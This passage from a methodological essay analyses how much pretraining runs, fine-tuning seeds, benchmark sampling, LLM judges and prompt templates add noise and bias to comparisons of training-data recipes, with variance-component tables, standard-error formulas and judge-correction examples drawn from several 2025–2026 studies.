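Each part has its own variance, called a *variance component*, and these variances add up if the parts are independent. Estimation starts at the lowest level. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model differ only through fine-tuning and sampling, so the spread between them gives the fine-tuning variance, σP² (which here includes the tiny sampling variance). The average of two copies varies between base models of the same recipe with variance σB² + σP²/2, so subtracting σP²/2 gives the base-model variance, σB². The average of a recipe's six models varies between recipes with variance σR²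 + σB²/3 + σP²/6, so subtracting the last two terms gives the recipe variance, σR².

Sampling contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. The fine-tuning seed contributed 2.1, the base model 2.7 and the data recipe 3.5. About half of the variance between models therefore came from the recipe and half from chance.

Even the recipe standard deviation of 3.5 points depends heavily on a single recipe. Models pretrained on one filtered version of a web corpus called DCLM-Baseline failed to refuse 66% of the time, while the averages for the other 24 recipes ranged from 46% to 58%. Recalculating from the published averages without that recipe gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, below the 2.7 for the base model. The 95% interval for the recipe's share of the variance is accordingly wide, from 13% to 72%.

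The components also changed when Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, and with 1,774 harmless prompts, which a model should not refuse.

| Prompts and judge | Recipe | Base model | Fine-tuning seed | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 23.4% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 26.5% |
| Harmless, WildGuard | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 28.3% |

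The last column shows how often a study with one model per recipe would reverse the order given by the averages of all six. Chang and colleagues measured this by taking every pair of recipes and comparing one model from each. On jailbreaks, the order was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons using WildGuard's labels.

The variance components predict roughly this figure. The true difference between two recipes has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. The error in a comparison of two single models has a standard deviation of √2 × √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 4.8 points. Because the two are nearly equal, the errors should reverse the order about a quarter of the time. Reversals occurred in 45% of comparisons when the recipes' six-model averages were less than 1 point apart, and in 0.6% when they were at least 8 points apart.

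More detailed findings depended even more on the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues measured each model's failure rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 on average between two fine-tuned copies of one base model, 0.811 between models from two pretraining runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 between models from different recipes. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of pairs after a new fine-tuning seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A red team that reports the worst jailbreak for one checkpoint has therefore learned rather little about the effect of the data that checkpoint was trained on.

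All of these models are small and come from one family, and an audit by Chang and colleagues showed that WildGuard often misclassifies refusals as compliance. The exact components will not carry over to other models or benchmarks.

### The standard error of a recipe's average

Suppose a team wants to estimate a recipe's expected score. It pretrains nB base models on the recipe and fine-tunes each one nP times. Base model i differs from the recipe's expected score by some amount bᵢ, and its fine-tuned copy j differs by a further pᵢⱼ. The error of the team's average is

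(1/nB) × Σ bᵢ + (1/(nB·nP)) × Σ pᵢⱼ.

The first sum has nB independent terms with variance σB². The second has nB·nP independent terms with variance σP². Averaging n independent terms divides their variance by n, so

standard error = √( σB²/nB + σP²/(nB·nP) ).

For one base model fine-tuned once, this gives √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. The table shows the formula's results for other designs, calculated from Chang and colleagues' unrounded components.

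| Base models (nB) | Fine-tuning runs of each (nP) | Models in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning one base model four times gives a less precise estimate than fine-tuning two base models once each, because nP appears only in the second term of the formula. More fine-tuning seeds average out the random variation from fine-tuning, but every copy has the same bᵢ. With unlimited seeds on one base model, the standard error would still be σB, or 2.7 points. With fewer than eight base models, no number of fine-tuning seeds would bring it down to 1 point. Adding a base model reduces both terms, because it also adds a fine-tuning run.

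This holds whatever the sizes of the two components, which matters because Chang and colleagues could not establish that σB is larger than σP on jailbreaks, where the 95% interval for σB² − σP² runs from −0.6 to 6.9 squared points. On harmless prompts, σB² was clearly larger than σP².

However, pretraining one of these 1-billion-parameter models took about 745 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it took about 30. This is probably the main reason researchers who repeat any part of training usually repeat the fine-tuning.

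### Why reusing a seed did not cancel the noise

Many teams give every recipe the same seed, as Necula and colleagues did for their 48 runs. This could make comparisons more precise if the errors of runs that share a seed were positively correlated. The variance of the difference between two runs is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of each run's result and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A shared seed would remove nine-tenths of the variance if ρ were 0.9, and none if ρ were 0.

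Chang and colleagues tested how much a seed determines the outcome of pretraining by repeating one of the DataDecide runs twice with its original seed. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, and the data came in the same order. Even so, the weights of runs from this seed differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of training, the repeated runs were about 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be.

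The likely cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow. Chang and colleagues suspect the backward pass of attention in particular, but did not isolate it.

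They then fine-tuned the repeated base models and compared the lists of failure rates as before. The lists correlated at 0.844 for models from two runs of the same pretraining seed, 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds, and 0.985 for models from copies of one base model. Two more pretraining runs shared either the starting weights or the data order with an existing run, and neither form of sharing raised the correlation.

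These correlations describe which prompts a model fails on, so they are only indirect evidence about ρ for average scores, but they give little reason to expect much cancellation. Using the same seed also controls less when the data change, because shuffling two different data sets with the same seed doesn't put them in the same order. The similarity between two models comes from sharing a base model, which models in alignment-data studies usually do.

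### Two fine-tuning sets on one base model

Chang and colleagues study pretraining recipes, so comparing two of them means comparing different base models. An alignment-data study can instead fine-tune the same base model on both data sets. If that model happens to refuse unusually often, it raises the refusal rate in both arms, and the increase cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

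The cancellation is complete only if the base model affects both arms equally. Suppose instead that the effect of switching data sets varies between base models with standard deviation σBD. If a team fine-tunes nB base models nP times on each of two data sets, then

standard error of the difference = √( σBD²/nB + 2σP²/(nB·nP) ).

With σP at 2.1 points and one base model, the second term alone contributes 3.0 points with one run per data set and 1.5 points with four. Extra fine-tuning seeds are therefore much more useful in this design than for estimating a recipe's average. They do not reduce the error from σBD, and a team with a single base model cannot estimate σBD.

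One experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that σBD can be large. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the instruction data with the same number from other public sources, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The failure rate on jailbreaks fell for base models from all three pretraining recipes they tried:

| Pretraining recipe | Original safety data | Replacement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
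| DCLM-Baseline | 49% | 25% | 24 points |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM-Baseline | 52.3% | 36.4% | 16 points |
| 50% Dolma, 50% DCLM-Baseline | 52.1% | 38.2% | 14 points |

Random variation in fine-tuning, about 2 points per model, is too small to explain the gap between the averages of 24 and 16, since each covers at least three models. Even a single run on any of these base models would have shown that the replacement data gave fewer failures, but the size of the reduction would have differed considerably between base models. If the true effect averaged 3 points and varied as much, some base models would show no gain or a loss.

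### A trend that vanished with new seeds

Chance differences between fine-tuning runs can produce a convincing pattern on their own. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to pick the one true statement out of three for each of 1,000 test images. They trained it on four amounts of data with the usual seed, 42. After the competition, they repeated all four runs with three new seeds, using the same examples at each size.

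| Training examples | Error with seed 42 (%) | Mean error, three new seeds (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 3.97 | 0.12 |
| 2,348 | 3.9 | 4.03 | 0.31 |
| 2,600 | 3.5 | 4.07 | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 4.07 | 0.38 |

With seed 42, errors fell steadily up to 2,600 examples. With the new seeds, the averages differed by only 0.1 points, or one test image. Most of the apparent trend came from one unusually bad run at 2,000 examples, and a lucky run at 2,600 supplied the rest. (The seed-42 run at 3,000 was not a clean comparison, because interruptions had restarted its data order.)

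A significance test did not reveal this. With seed 42, moving from 2,000 to 2,348 examples reduced the error by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0. Hoque and Hossain computed this interval by resampling the test questions, so, like the intervals in *LIMA*, it left out variation between training runs.

The results from the new seeds don't rule out a true effect of half a point from the amount of data. Pooling the four standard deviations gives a σ of about 0.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference between two three-run averages extends about 0.6 points either way.

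### A noise floor of several points

The variation was far larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building better training sets before they repeated one configuration, a LoRA fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 59,000 reasoning examples. The seed determined the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data.

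| Seed | Mean accuracy (%) | Logic score (%) | Missing the requested answer line (%) | Median reasoning length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 | 152 |

The accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7 points. Every effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured from single runs was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one accuracy effect, a difference of 6.9 points between two training schedules, which they had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

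Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation σ, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs scored almost the same and the third scored much worse, so the variation may come from occasional bad runs rather than a steady scatter. The model from the third run also frequently left out the requested answer line.

σ depends on the measure as well as the model. While accuracy swung by 7.7 points, all three models wrote their reasoning in Greek on essentially every question, and their reasoning was of similar length. A single run could reliably show that fine-tuning had changed the language of the reasoning, because the original model never reasoned in Greek.

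A large σ weakens null results too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on 15,607 random examples. They concluded that "data selection does nothing" because the models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, respectively. If σ is 4.4 points here as well, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the selected data could easily be several points better or worse than the random data.

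### Recipes that sometimes fail

A standard deviation describes a recipe's results poorly if most runs succeed and a few collapse. To measure how often this happens, Choi and colleagues trained nine language models to detect false answers to questions, using four amounts of data for each model. They ran each of the 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was below 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

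One recipe, run 59 times, trained RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, on 2,000 examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 failed. The mean was 0.884, though almost no run scored near that. If the successful runs averaged 0.97, the failed ones averaged about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

A study of this recipe with one run would report either an excellent result or a useless one. Even with five runs, the probability that all succeed is (47/59)⁵, or 32%, and the researchers would then see a high mean with a tiny standard deviation. Of the 36 recipes, 27 had a mean above 0.70, and 15 of those 27 failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

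If a recipe fails with probability f, the probability of n successful runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1, this first falls below 10% at n = 22. A team that sees 22 successes and no failures can therefore say with 90% confidence that the recipe fails less than 10% of the time. To say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, the team needs 59 successes and no failures. With five successes and no failures, it can rule out only failure rates above 37%, at 90% confidence.

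Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish this information in a *recipe card*. The card would list the minimum acceptable score, the highest tolerable failure rate, the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number of failures, and an upper bound on the failure rate. Developers would have to fix the thresholds and the number of runs before training. In a random sample of 198 published descriptions of fine-tuned models, 110 gave a seed, and 92 of those seeds were 42. Three descriptions reported results from more than one run, and none gave a failure rate. One said the released model was the best of three seeds.

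The failure rate also depended on the training settings and the data. Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one set of settings and 2% under another that trained longer with a smaller learning rate, among other changes. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data. A σ or failure rate measured on one recipe may not hold for another recipe in the same table.

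In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found similar differences between tasks when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds. By their formula, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, which has a very large training set, to 18.2 on RTE, which has a much smaller one. On MultiRC, a reading test, the mean was 79.0 and the standard deviation 12.2, which is consistent with four runs near 85 and one near 55. Training set size was only weakly related to the spread.

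These are classifiers, and a chat model scored on open-ended answers may not collapse in the same way. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low score with seed 43 shows that a large modern model can also have an occasional bad run.

### Which data effects survive new seeds

Some properties of training data have effects that recur from seed to seed, and others do not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, compared three kinds of effect in 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained on pairs of subjects, such as algebra and calculus, here called A and B:

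- *Composition* is the change in accuracy on B from adding examples of A to the training set.
- *Order* is the difference in total accuracy between training on A then B and training on B then A.
- *Arrangement* is the difference in accuracy on B between mixing the two subjects and training on A then B.

They measured each effect for many combinations of model and subjects, with five seeds per combination. The *reliability* of an effect is the share of the variance in single-seed measurements that comes from real differences between combinations:

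reliability = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within),

where σwithin is the spread between seeds.

| Effect | σ between combinations (points) | σ within (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Order | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.52 |
| Arrangement | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

If a team measures arrangement once for each of several models, about 80% of the variance in its results will be due to chance. Averaging k seeds raises a reliability of R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). By this formula, arrangement would need about 17 seeds to match the reliability of composition with one. This comparison favors composition, because adding examples of A also makes the training set larger, and Chen and colleagues found that more data reliably helped.

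An effect measured with low reliability can still be nonzero on average, but single measurements cannot show for which models or subjects it is larger. When Chen and colleagues added up accuracy on both subjects, the total was 4.8 points higher on average with mixed training than with sequential training, and it was higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. About three-quarters of the gain came from the subject that the sequential models had learned first and partly forgotten.

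Part of the spread within each combination came from the test rather than the training. Chen and colleagues scored each model on four answers to each of 120 problems, or 480 answers per subject. They attribute 86% of the variance between seeds within one execution of their protocol to the random sampling of those answers. Chang and colleagues sampled about 64,000 responses per model, so sampling contributed only 0.15 points. Chen and colleagues could have reduced their sampling variance without further training by collecting more answers per problem.

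Results varied more when Chen and colleagues repeated the whole experiment than they did between seeds. The largest order effect in the main comparison was 6.2 points, averaged over three seeds, which passed the threshold they had set for a detectable effect. When they ran the same protocol twice more, they got +1.0 and −1.5 points. The spread between seeds accounted for only about a fifth of the variance between these repetitions. Four of the six subject pairs kept the same sign when repeated, and two reversed.

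## Errors introduced by judges and test questions

Collecting more answers reduces *random* error, such as the sampling error that Chen and colleagues had, but not *systematic* error. For example, if a judge accepts wrong answers more readily when they are long, a recipe that produces long answers will score too high however many questions are used. An ordinary confidence interval covers only random error.

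### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the random error of a benchmark score into two parts. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since another equally suitable set would contain more or fewer that the model finds hard. *Prediction noise* comes from the model's answers, which differ each time it responds to the same question. If A(x, ε) is model A's score on question x with answer-sampling seed ε, then

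Var[A] = Varₓ( E_ε[A] ) + Eₓ( Var_ε[A] ).

The first term, the data variance, measures how much the model's average score differs between questions. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much its score differs between answers to one question. With N questions and K answers to each,

standard error = √( (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N ).

If a judge grades the same answer differently from one pass to the next, that variation behaves like prediction noise, because each new answer gets a new grade.

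More questions reduce both terms, while more answers per question reduce only the second. A team collecting 400 answers in total would therefore do better with 400 questions answered once than with 80 questions answered five times. But most teams use an existing benchmark, and sampling more answers takes much less work than writing more questions.

Two models usually answer the same questions, which allows a *paired* comparison. The variance of the difference between their scores on a question is

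Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B].

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and much of the data noise cancels. Prediction noise does not cancel, because each model samples its answers independently. It is therefore usually the larger part of the noise left after pairing, and averaging several answers per question removes most of it. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise in paired comparisons.

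The table shows typical results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

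Either step alone helps moderately, and using both makes it possible to detect differences about a third as large as before. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a coding model trained from the same checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison. Averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

All of Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the balance between prediction noise and data noise may be different for open-ended chat. The balance also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although the total noise was about the same.

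Neither part includes variation between training runs. A training seed shifts a model's answers to many questions at once, so its effect doesn't average out over questions. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On the NQ benchmark, significant differences were more common than chance in the questions and answers would produce, while on HellaSwag they were less common.

### The standard error of an MT-Bench score

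DEITA reports each model's mean MT-Bench score but not the spread between questions, so estimating the standard error requires an assumption. If the grades for the 80 questions, each averaged over its two turns, have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the model's score is 2/√80, or 0.22. That standard deviation would put about two-thirds of questions within 2 points of the mean, which seems plausible for a model that averages 6 and is much better at writing than at mathematics. Using the 160 answers instead of the 80 questions would make the standard error too small, because the second answer to a question continues the same conversation as the first.

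To compare two such models, suppose also that their grades correlate at 0.6 across questions and that half of the remaining variance is prediction and judging noise.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per turn | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Paired, one answer per turn | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Paired, five answers averaged | 0.15 | 0.30 |

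In a paired comparison with one answer per question, a gain would have to exceed 0.39 to be significant. DEITA's gain of 0.43 from selecting for complexity would meet that threshold, but its gains of 0.35 each from quality and diversity would not. The threshold is proportional to the assumed standard deviation, rising from 0.29 for a standard deviation of 1.5 to 0.49 for one of 2.5. Variation between runs raises it further. If the standard deviation between runs, σ, were only 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.48, and only the full recipe's gain of 0.62 would exceed it.

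### How a judge's mistakes change a rate

Systematic error is easiest to analyse when the judge labels each answer correct or incorrect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge using two measures from medical testing. *Sensitivity*, q1, is the probability that the judge accepts an answer that human graders consider correct. *Specificity*, q0, is the probability that it rejects an answer that human graders consider incorrect.

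Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a fraction q1 of the correct answers and 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones, so

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The same formula applies to win rates if "correct" means that people prefer the answer.

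Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both recipes, so J is 0.7. Recipe A's model is right 60% of the time and recipe B's 70%. The judge accepts 62% of A's answers (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 69% of B's. The constant 1 − q0 cancels in the subtraction, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 0.7 × 10, or 7. B still scores higher, but detecting a gap of 7 points takes about twice as many questions as detecting one of 10.

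Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers (sensitivity 0.9), but it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's (specificity 0.9 and 0.8). It therefore accepts 58% of A's answers (0.54 + 0.04) and 62% of B's (0.54 + 0.08), so two equally good models appear 4 points apart. Adding questions makes this false difference more statistically significant. In an unpaired test, the expected gap would reach p = 0.05 at about 1,150 questions per model, and at 10,000 it would be nearly six standard errors from zero.

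### Why the errors may differ between recipes

Data recipes often change the length and style of a model's answers, and judges tend to reward both. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of short wrong answers but only 70% of long ones. If all of recipe A's wrong answers are short and half of recipe B's are long, the judge's specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, the same values that produced the false gap of 4 points.

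AlpacaEval's length correction removed roughly three-quarters of the difference in win rate that Dubois and colleagues found between a model's concise and detailed answers. The rest may be residual bias, or the detailed answers may have been better. The correction can also remove real improvement, because a recipe may lengthen answers by teaching the model to be more complete. It adjusts only for length, so a judge's preference for headings, lists or a confident tone remains.

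MT-Bench scores have no standard length correction, which makes one of DEITA's results hard to interpret. Besides their main pool, Liu and colleagues used a weaker pool of 100,000 examples from older public datasets. A model trained on a random selection from this pool scored 4.93, compared with 5.65 for one trained on the longest responses and 5.67 for one trained on the responses rated highest by Evol Quality, their trained quality scorer. In this pool, selecting by length therefore raised the score almost as much as selecting by Evol Quality. Training on longer responses may have improved the model's answers, or it may only have made them longer and led GPT-4 to grade them more generously.

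Using related models to select the data and judge the result is another risk, because any preference they share will look like an improvement in the data. DEITA used ChatGPT as its ranker and GPT-4 as its judge, and both are OpenAI models. MT-Bench's grading prompt for GPT-4 also lists the same five qualities that ChatGPT was told to improve when it rewrote responses for Evol Quality, plus accuracy. In *From Macro to Micro*, Nemotron was both writer and judge.

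Human graders provide a partial check. For DEITA, Liu and colleagues first tried crowd workers, whose judgments were inconsistent, and then recruited four fellow researchers. The graders compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts from LIMA's test set without knowing which model had written which. DEITA's model won 34 comparisons against the model trained on random data, tied 43 and lost 23. Liu and colleagues call this "a significant advantage", but they don't report a statistical test.

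A *sign test* drops the ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 34 to 23. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.19, so the result is not significant by the usual standard. With ties included, DEITA's net lead is 11 wins per 100 prompts, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 26. The same proportions would have reached p = 0.05 with about 180 prompts. The human grades favor DEITA, as GPT-4's do, but there are too few of them to rule out that GPT-4's preferences account for much of DEITA's measured gain.

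### What it costs to correct a judge

In practice, a team has to estimate q1 and q0 from a *calibration set* of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The estimates add error of their own. If n is the number of answers in the test and the calibration set holds m1 correct and m0 incorrect ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error of the corrected rate as

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

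More test answers shrink only the first term. If people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from recipe B in the example of two equal models, the 95% interval for its corrected rate extends 6.7 points either way, even with unlimited test answers. If they also label 200 of recipe A's answers in the same way, the interval for the difference extends 8.6 points either way. The correction removes the false gap of 4 points but leaves an uncertainty about twice as large.

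Alternatively, people could grade 200 answers from each model without using the judge, which would give an interval of plus or minus 9.6 points. If the true rate is 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that calibrating a judge is better than direct human grading only when both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

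To save labels, a team might calibrate the judge on one model's answers and use the same q1 and q0 for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a paper from May 2026, shows how badly this can go. With shared values, subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

corrected difference = (p_B − p_A) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Shared calibration only magnifies the uncorrected difference between the models. If the judge has put them in the wrong order, they stay in that order and the gap looks larger. In the example of two equal models, calibrating on A's answers would turn the false gap of 4 points into 5.

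Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives two judges' estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
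| Separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Dividing the uncorrected −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table. Separate calibration removed the confident error, but dividing by a number near zero made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from human labels of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine them, got the order right but roughly tripled the gap.

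Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to use shared calibration, but one that includes zero does not guarantee that shared calibration is accurate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval included zero for both judges, yet shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 and 5.7 points.

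### An audit of a safety judge

Chang and colleagues compared pretraining recipes using refusal rates from the WildGuard classifier, and measured its errors by hand. Two of them independently labelled 400 responses from the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels, then settled their disagreements. When the sample was weighted to match the full set of responses, WildGuard labelled 54.9% as non-refusals and the annotators labelled 29.7%. WildGuard identified 97.7% of the true non-refusals (its sensitivity), but only 52.8% of the responses it labelled as non-refusals were correct, which implies a specificity of about 0.63.

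Averaged over all the models, WildGuard's non-refusal rate was 0.528. Chang and colleagues adjusted it to 0.278, with a 95% interval of 0.230 to 0.324, by multiplying the rates by WildGuard's *precision*, the share of its non-refusal labels that the annotators confirmed. Precision was 0.55 for one source of prompts and 0.48 for the other. The formula with q1 and q0, which they did not use, gives a similar average, about 0.26.

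The two methods give very different estimates of the differences between recipes. The recipes' unadjusted averages run from 46% to 66%. Multiplying by precision narrows that range to 25% to 35%, while the formula, with one sensitivity and specificity for all recipes, widens it to about 15% to 48%. Multiplication assumes that every recipe has the same precision, but precision rises with the true rate of non-refusal. With WildGuard's sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 0.32 for a recipe with a true rate of 15% and 0.71 for one with a true rate of 48%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, corrections that assumed a constant precision became biased when the true rate changed, but the formula did not.

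The formula requires WildGuard to have the same sensitivity and specificity for every recipe, which the audit could not establish because it included only about 16 responses per recipe. A test for differences in precision between recipes gave p = 0.32, which Chang and colleagues say is not evidence that WildGuard errs equally on all of them. Their estimates of how much variance comes from the recipe, the base model and the fine-tuning seed hardly changed after the adjustment (49%, 32% and 19%, compared with 51%, 31% and 18%). The adjustment multiplied every rate by nearly the same number, which would be expected to leave these shares almost unchanged, so their stability doesn't show that they are free of judge error.

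Another set of human labels suggests that the errors can differ even between models trained on the same data. For two models from different pretraining runs of one recipe, WildGuard gave identical non-refusal rates of 49.3%, while annotators' rates for the same responses were 26.7% and 33.9%. With fewer than 300 responses per model, chance could explain the 7.2-point difference between the annotators' rates, but it is larger than many of the gaps between recipes.

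Human labels have systematic errors too. In the 400-response audit, the annotators disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, and the same annotator chose "refusal" in 27 of those cases. A different pair of annotators might have produced a noticeably different "true" rate.

### Prompt templates, decoding and scoring rules

Before scoring any model, a team has to choose how to word the prompt, how to sample answers and how to extract a verdict from them. Even if it uses the same settings for every model, the result may hold only for those settings. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral v0.3 and Yi 1.5). They combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings (always taking the most likely token, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7) and zero,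 three or five worked examples in the prompt. They scored either the model's written answer or the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers. Most benchmarks allowed 48 configurations, and the questions stayed the same throughout.

The table shows the share of configurations that ranked each benchmark's least stable pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. The maximum possible share is 50%.

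| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations against the majority | Orderings of the three models seen (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings, although one ranking appeared only with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, part of the instability came from switching between written answers and probabilities. The share fell to 36.1% with written answers alone, and the order never changed with probabilities alone.

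These percentages include reversals of any size. Two models of almost equal ability will often swap places even if no setting changes either score by much, so a figure near 50% may only mean that the models are close. Data studies usually compare close models, so their rankings are prone to such reversals. However, their models share a base model and differ only in fine-tuning data, which could make them respond more similarly to a change of template. *SafetyRepro* did not test such models. A recipe whose examples resemble one template could still gain an advantage that disappears with another.

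The scoring rule can affect results as much as the template. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models scored 19.6 points higher on the open-ended form of a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 4.8 points higher on that of BBQ, but 9.2 points lower on that of MMLU. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

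In DEITA, whether one data-selection method beat random selection depended on the benchmark. Selecting examples by their InsTag tags scored higher than random selection on MT-Bench, 6.09 to 5.84, but lower on AlpacaEval, 72.8% to 73.9%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but a paper that reported only one of these benchmarks would have listed the method as a success or a failure depending on which it chose.

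## How many training runs a comparison needs

A team can work out how many runs it needs from the run-to-run variation, σ, and the smallest gain it wants to detect, δ. In the six-run example, three runs of each recipe gave only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of 0.3 points. The team would need about 11 runs of each to reach 80% power, the usual target.

### Deriving the number of runs

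If the team trains each of two recipes n times, the difference between their means has standard error

SE = σ√(2/n).

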